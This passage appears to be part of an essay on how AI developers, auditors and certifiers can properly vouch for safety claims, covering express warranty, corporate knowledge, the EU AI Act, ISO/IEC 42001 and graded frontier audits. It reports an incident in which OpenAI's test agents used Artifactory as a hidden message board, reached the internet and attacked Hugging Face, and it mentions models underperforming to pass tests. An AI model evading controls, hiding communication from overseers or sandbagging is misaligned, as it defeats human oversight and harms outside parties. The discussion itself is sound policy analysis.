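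How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm that a false claim would do, so higher stakes require more evidence, as Turri thinks they do for guarantees. It also depends on the effort needed to obtain the evidence. Both the harm and the effort are small for a detector of AI-written text and enormous for a claim that a frontier model won't cause a catastrophe. In the second case, the harm is a reason to demand more evidence and the effort is a reason to accept less, so it is sensible to require a more modest claim. If showing that a sandbox will hold would take too much effort, its developer can instead state which attacks it has tried.

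Express warranty is the strictest of these rules for a speaker who is wrong. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a seller who states a fact about goods as part of the bargain warrants that it is true. The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or intend to create a warranty. A locksmith who sells a bolt as hardened steel, relying on a supplier's forged certificate, owes the buyer damages even if no locksmith could have spotted the forgery. Vague praise such as "a first-rate lock" creates no warranty.

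These rules treat careful mistakes and lucky guesses quite differently.

| Rule | A careful speaker who turns out to be wrong | A careless speaker who turns out to be right |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not liable if sincere and reasonable | Probably not liable |
| Unfair Competition Law | Liable if the public was likely to be deceived | Probably not liable for deception |
| Reasonable-basis rule | Has complied with this rule | Liable |
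| Express warranty | Liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge norm of assertion, for comparison | Improper, perhaps with an excuse | Improper |

None of these laws requires exactly what the knowledge norm does. A legislature that wanted developers to say only what they knew could combine the reasonable-basis rule with something like express warranty, so that developers' claims would have to be both well grounded and true. This would still allow a few Gettier cases, where a well-grounded claim is true only by luck, but a legislature need not worry about them.

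Express warranty would also have to cover more people, because it mainly protects buyers and Hugging Face hadn't bought the agents that attacked it. Courts also disagree about whether software supplied online counts as goods. But the rule's great advantage for people who have to rely on a company's word is that nobody has to find out what the company knew.

### What a company knows

Under the other rules, somebody may have to find out what a company knew, and that knowledge is spread among many people. Suppose a hospital pharmacist knows that a batch of medicine is contaminated, and a receptionist who hasn't heard tells a patient that it is safe. The receptionist has made an honest mistake, but the patient would hardly accept that the hospital had made one too, since its pharmacist knew about the contamination.

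Suppose the pharmacist has tested the medicine and knows it is safe, and the receptionist tells the patient so without asking anyone. The statement is true, and someone at the hospital knows it, but the patient was lucky. For the hospital to speak properly, the pharmacist's knowledge has to be the reason for what the receptionist says, and working at the same hospital doesn't make it the reason.

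In other cases, no one person knows the whole truth. Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim follows from what its members know combined. One engineer might know that the reasoning monitors don't run on a certain test, and another might know that the test uses the company's most dangerous model. Together, these facts imply that the model's reasoning isn't monitored during that test, but neither engineer knows this.

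American courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, and some have also combined what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rules, "the bank knows them all", and the appeals court approved. Otherwise, a company could avoid responsibility by dividing up the work so that nobody understood it. In fraud cases, however, other courts have refused to combine employees' knowledge and have required at least one person who meant to deceive. That seems right too, because several employees can each know part of the truth without any of them intending to deceive.

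Companies are also a clear exception to the KK principle. A person who wonders whether she knows that a door is locked can at least consult her memory, but a chief executive can't find out what the night shift has noticed by thinking about it. A company knows that it knows something only if somebody has asked the right people and passed on the answer. Turri's requirement is therefore largely procedural for a company. Before the company guarantees something, someone has to trace the claim back to the employees who know and check that they still stand by it.

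OpenAI's technical report describes how this can go wrong. Around 26 May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using the hidden message board and getting onto the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. When Artifactory broke down a week later, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know that the message board existed. They repaired the service, the tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

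In the ordinary legal sense, OpenAI probably knew by late May that some of its agents had got round its controls. But the leaders who let the tests resume in July apparently didn't know how the agents had done it, and they were the people who needed to know. "OpenAI knew" is therefore a poor guide to blame, because it could mean that an executive ignored a warning or that a warning never reached an executive. The effect on the people at Hugging Face was the same either way, but the two failures call for different remedies.

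OpenAI published its sentence about continuous monitoring on 28 May, at about the time the internal team saw the agent on the internet. It isn't publicly known whether the people who approved the sentence had heard about this, and this could matter a great deal under SB 53. If they hadn't, they may have acted in good faith, but a court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish the sentence without asking the people who watched the tests. OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules on when staff must report such concerns and who can stop a test.

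## What a safety certificate for an AI system vouches for, 2024 to 2026

A company that has trouble finding out what its own staff know can ask someone else to check, and may get a certificate at the end of it. A certificate is a formal statement, by a product's maker or by an outsider, that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. Suppose a cyclist buys a certified helmet. To conclude that it is safe for riding to work, she needs three premises:

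1. The design met the standard when a laboratory tested it.
2. Her helmet is like the ones the laboratory tested.
3. A helmet that meets the standard is safe enough for riding to work.

The laboratory vouches for its test results, but nobody vouches for the third premise, that the standard is good enough. If the committee that wrote the standard chose too gentle a test, she could be badly hurt even though everyone who signed the certificate told the truth. If she is 99% sure of the first two premises together but only 80% sure of the third, her doubt about the helmet could be as high as 21%, and a more careful laboratory could remove only one percentage point.

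Decades of accident records help show whether helmet standards work. AI standards are too new to have such records, and some don't exist yet.

### The EU's declaration of conformity

Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, ranking job applicants is a high-risk use of AI, as are credit scoring and border control. A firm that sells software for ranking applicants (the "provider", in the Act's terms) must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It then signs a declaration that the system conforms to the Act and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles.

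The provider must state that it issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility" (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*). By drawing up the declaration, it also assumes responsibility for complying with the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 47*). It must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity*).

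A customer might think the CE marking means that an official has tested the software. In fact, the firm examines its own quality management and technical documents and decides for itself whether they meet the requirements. Most stand-alone high-risk systems work this way. The main exceptions are:

- Biometric systems, such as face recognition. The provider needs a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, unless it has fully applied the official European standards.
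- AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The provider follows the existing procedure for the product, which usually involves a notified body if the product is risky.

When a notified body assesses a biometric system under the EU AI Act, it starts from the provider's documents. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to carry out adequate tests of its own.

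None of this is compulsory yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Cobalt explains that the standards and conformity assessment arrangements are still unfinished. The delay therefore makes sense, because a provider who signed today would be vouching for an "appropriate" level of accuracy before anyone had agreed how to measure it.

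The declaration does cover part of the third premise. The Act requires the provider to judge that the risk remaining after its precautions is acceptable, so a provider that knows its software is dangerous can't truthfully declare conformity just because its paperwork is in order. But the provider makes this judgement itself, and the Act doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk, so two providers could honestly disagree about the same software.

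### Safety reports under the EU code of practice

The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems with particular uses. They don't fit a general-purpose model, which a customer may use to write a poem or debug a program, so its developer doesn't sign a declaration of conformity or add a CE marking. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

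A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, normally before releasing it in Europe. The developer has to explain why it concluded that the risks are acceptable, justify its safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It should also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

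These reports resemble safety cases more than certificates. A provider of recruitment software declares that it has met the requirements, whereas a developer following the code has to argue that its model's risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can dispute the argument. The developer must also consider what would defeat its conclusion, which is part of what Turri wants from a guarantor. But the public may see only a summary, and the AI Office's receipt of a report doesn't mean it has approved the model.

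### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Companies can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The standard covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risks. An outside auditor checks that the management system runs as the company has documented it, and returns every year. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a separate standard for certifiers, which covers how much time an audit should take and how to suspend or withdraw a certificate.

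Modulos, which sells compliance software, acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 certification "says nothing about a single AI product" and that a certified organisation can still release a weak model. The certifier BSI says the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts such standards, which concern an organisation's practices, with the EU's AI Act, which concerns individual systems.

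The certificate still has some value. At OpenAI in July 2026, the leaders who let the tests resume hadn't heard about the agents' message board, although other staff had. A good audit of how staff report problems might have found that weakness, though it couldn't have established whether the agents would break out.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in other fields word their conclusions according to how much checking they did. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor checks less and normally reports that nothing they saw suggests a serious misstatement. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor checks more and gives a positive opinion, for instance that a company's accounts are fair in all important respects. Even reasonable assurance is "high but not an absolute level of assurance", according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked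 Questions* (2025), a guide from an international body that sets standards for auditors.

An auditor can know that nothing came to its attention without having looked for anything, so that conclusion is only as informative as the search behind it. Suppose one in five companies has a serious gap in its safeguards. A short review would find such a gap 40% of the time and a thorough one 90% of the time, and neither ever reports a gap that isn't there. The chance that a company has a gap is then about 13% after a clean short review and about 2.4% after a clean thorough one.

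### Graded audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI developers. It recommends that auditors examine whole companies, including models that only employees use, because a company can secure its public service well and still leave the model easy to steal.

| Level | Length of audit | What auditors take on trust | What they could miss | Rough cost |
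|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | That the parts they sample are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | That their monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
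| 4 | Continuous | Very little | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. When they wrote in January 2026, nobody could yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Auditors at levels 1 and 3 could both report no sign of a dangerous ability, and without the levels, a reader wouldn't know how differently to treat the two reports.

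American lawmakers have mostly started with the narrower question of whether developers follow the rules. Illinois passed the first American law requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent compliance audits, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has chosen a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which Senator McNerney's office says takes effect in January. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of that bill describes two grades, one for meeting legal requirements and one for substantially exceeding them. A companion law will prevent unregistered auditors from offering AI audits in the state, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party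 audits of frontier AI*.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would require two kinds of check. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had substantially complied with their own safety frameworks. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The very largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess at least every six months whether their precautions were adequate.

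The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against some chance of an attack that killed hundreds of people. Auditors have no established method for this. The lead assessor would certify that the report was accurate and complete, that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that it had followed the regulations, all of which are easier to know. But once the developer had responded to the report, the assessor would also have to sign an opinion on whether the developer's actions were adequate, which would come much closer to vouching for safety.

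Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so they may hire auditors before those standards exist.

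### Who answers for a mistake

The table applies the knowledge norm to each document. "Vouches" means the issuer formally takes responsibility for a claim so that others can rely on it.

| Document | What the issuer does | What the issuer must know | Who bears the loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity | Vouches that the system meets the Act's requirements | That it meets each of them | The provider, through fines and some compensation; injured people bear the rest |
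| Report under the EU code | Asserts, with reasons, that the risks are acceptable | That they are acceptable | Mostly the people harmed, though the developer may face fines |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Vouches for the management system | That it meets the standard and runs as documented | Mostly customers who took it for a certificate of the model |
| Limited assurance | Asserts that it found nothing seriously wrong | What it examined and what it found | Mostly people who relied on it, unless the auditor was negligent |
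| Reasonable assurance | Vouches for a positive opinion | That the opinion is right in all important respects | The same people, though the auditor has more to answer for |
| Assessment under the House bill | Vouches for its report and gives an opinion on the precautions | That the report is complete and the opinion is right | Mostly the people harmed; the assessor may lose its licence |

None of these issuers offers the compensation that Paterson's definition of a guarantee requires. In the first case, the law provides some of it. Revised EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 let people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. An applicant wrongly rejected by the ranking software hasn't been injured in this sense and would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

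Recovering money from the certifier is harder. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was certifying its quality system. TÜV Rheinland had assessed the company's documents and procedures, which contained no record of the industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to test such devices or make surprise inspections, but had to act if they had evidence that something was wrong. After years of litigation, French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women who had received the implants.

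The House bill would go further and protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over deaths and serious injuries, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the assessor's wilful misconduct had caused them. But an assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. The licence is like the deposit in Turri's game, which a guarantor forfeits even for a careful mistake. The threat of losing it might encourage assessors to be thorough, but would not compensate victims.

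### What a developer learns from an outside check

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. Its test misses the ability 20% of the time and never reports an ability that isn't there. The test finds nothing, so the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2.2%. The developer then hires an auditor, who also finds nothing.

| What the auditor does | Chance that the model has the ability |
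|---|---|
| Reads the developer's results | 2.2% |
| Repeats the same test, which would miss the same models | 2.2% |
| Runs a different test, with half of its misses due to a cause the two tests share | 1.2% |
| Runs an equally good test that is fully independent | 0.4% |

An auditor who only reads a developer's test results adds no evidence about the model. A developer that cites such an audit as confirmation of its tests is like the man Wittgenstein imagined, who bought several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true. At level 1, auditors run some tests of their own but take most of the company's statements at face value. In Paterson's view, nobody can properly vouch for someone merely because someone else has.

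Surplus evidence comes from a different test, and it adds less the more assumptions the two tests share. The same is true of the legs of a safety case. If both tests assume the model is performing as well as it can, a model that performs below its ability could pass both. Level 2 auditors are supposed to look for this.

An auditor can also help the developer without testing the model, by checking whether staff ran the test as they described, whether they left out unfavourable results, and whether they tested the same model that customers use. This gives the developer more reason to trust its existing evidence, just as a laboratory that certifies a thermometer gives a nurse more reason to trust the readings. If the developer already knew that the model lacked the ability being tested for, it may now know that it knows. Interviews with staff can help in the same way.

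However, no auditor can give a developer second-order knowledge of something it doesn't know. If the test was too weak to reveal the ability, an auditor who confirms that staff ran it properly makes the developer more confident in a poor test. This may be a common problem, since the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

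The auditor also has to be willing to report bad news. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House agreement doesn't define who counts as a qualified or independent auditor. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators would keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Brundage and colleagues think the payment rule is necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. At level 3, they would have someone other than the developer pay for the audit.

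### Certificates or records

The best argument for certifying AI systems despite the uncertainty is that people have to make decisions anyway. A hospital manager who must choose software for reading scans this month can't study each developer's test logs, and without a certificate he may believe the most persuasive salesman. A certificate requires somebody to check the product first, and it helps careful developers stand out from careless ones. It also identifies who is responsible for the claim. The Transparency Coalition points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. A certifier can therefore lose a great deal by being wrong, although that risk evidently didn't deter Arthur Andersen.

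The alternative is to make developers keep detailed records that outsiders can examine, without anyone declaring the system safe. Navaie's code for AI safety research reflects this idea. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 in similar terms, with companies disclosing the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies verifying their claims. If a model later does something unexpected, investigators can use the records to find which test should have caught it, whereas a certificate shows only that its issuer was satisfied at the time.

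Certificates can also mislead. Desai cautions that customers may mistake a narrow favourable finding for an endorsement of the whole system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Because developers keep changing their models, an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse automatically after any important change, but they admit that there is no agreement on which changes are important.

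Records are useful only if someone reads them. Developers would also want to keep much of the detail secret. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, developers and assessors would keep full assessments and supporting material for at least five years, but the public would see redacted versions and couldn't get the rest from the government through a freedom of information request.

A certificate seems worth having for software that ranks job applicants, because regulators can specify much of what the software should do and measure its mistakes over thousands of applications. They can do neither for a claim that a frontier model won't cause a catastrophe, so anyone who certified that claim would be vouching for something nobody yet knows. An auditor could still properly certify a developer's records, because it can know that the developer ran the tests it reported and didn't leave out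 the bad results.
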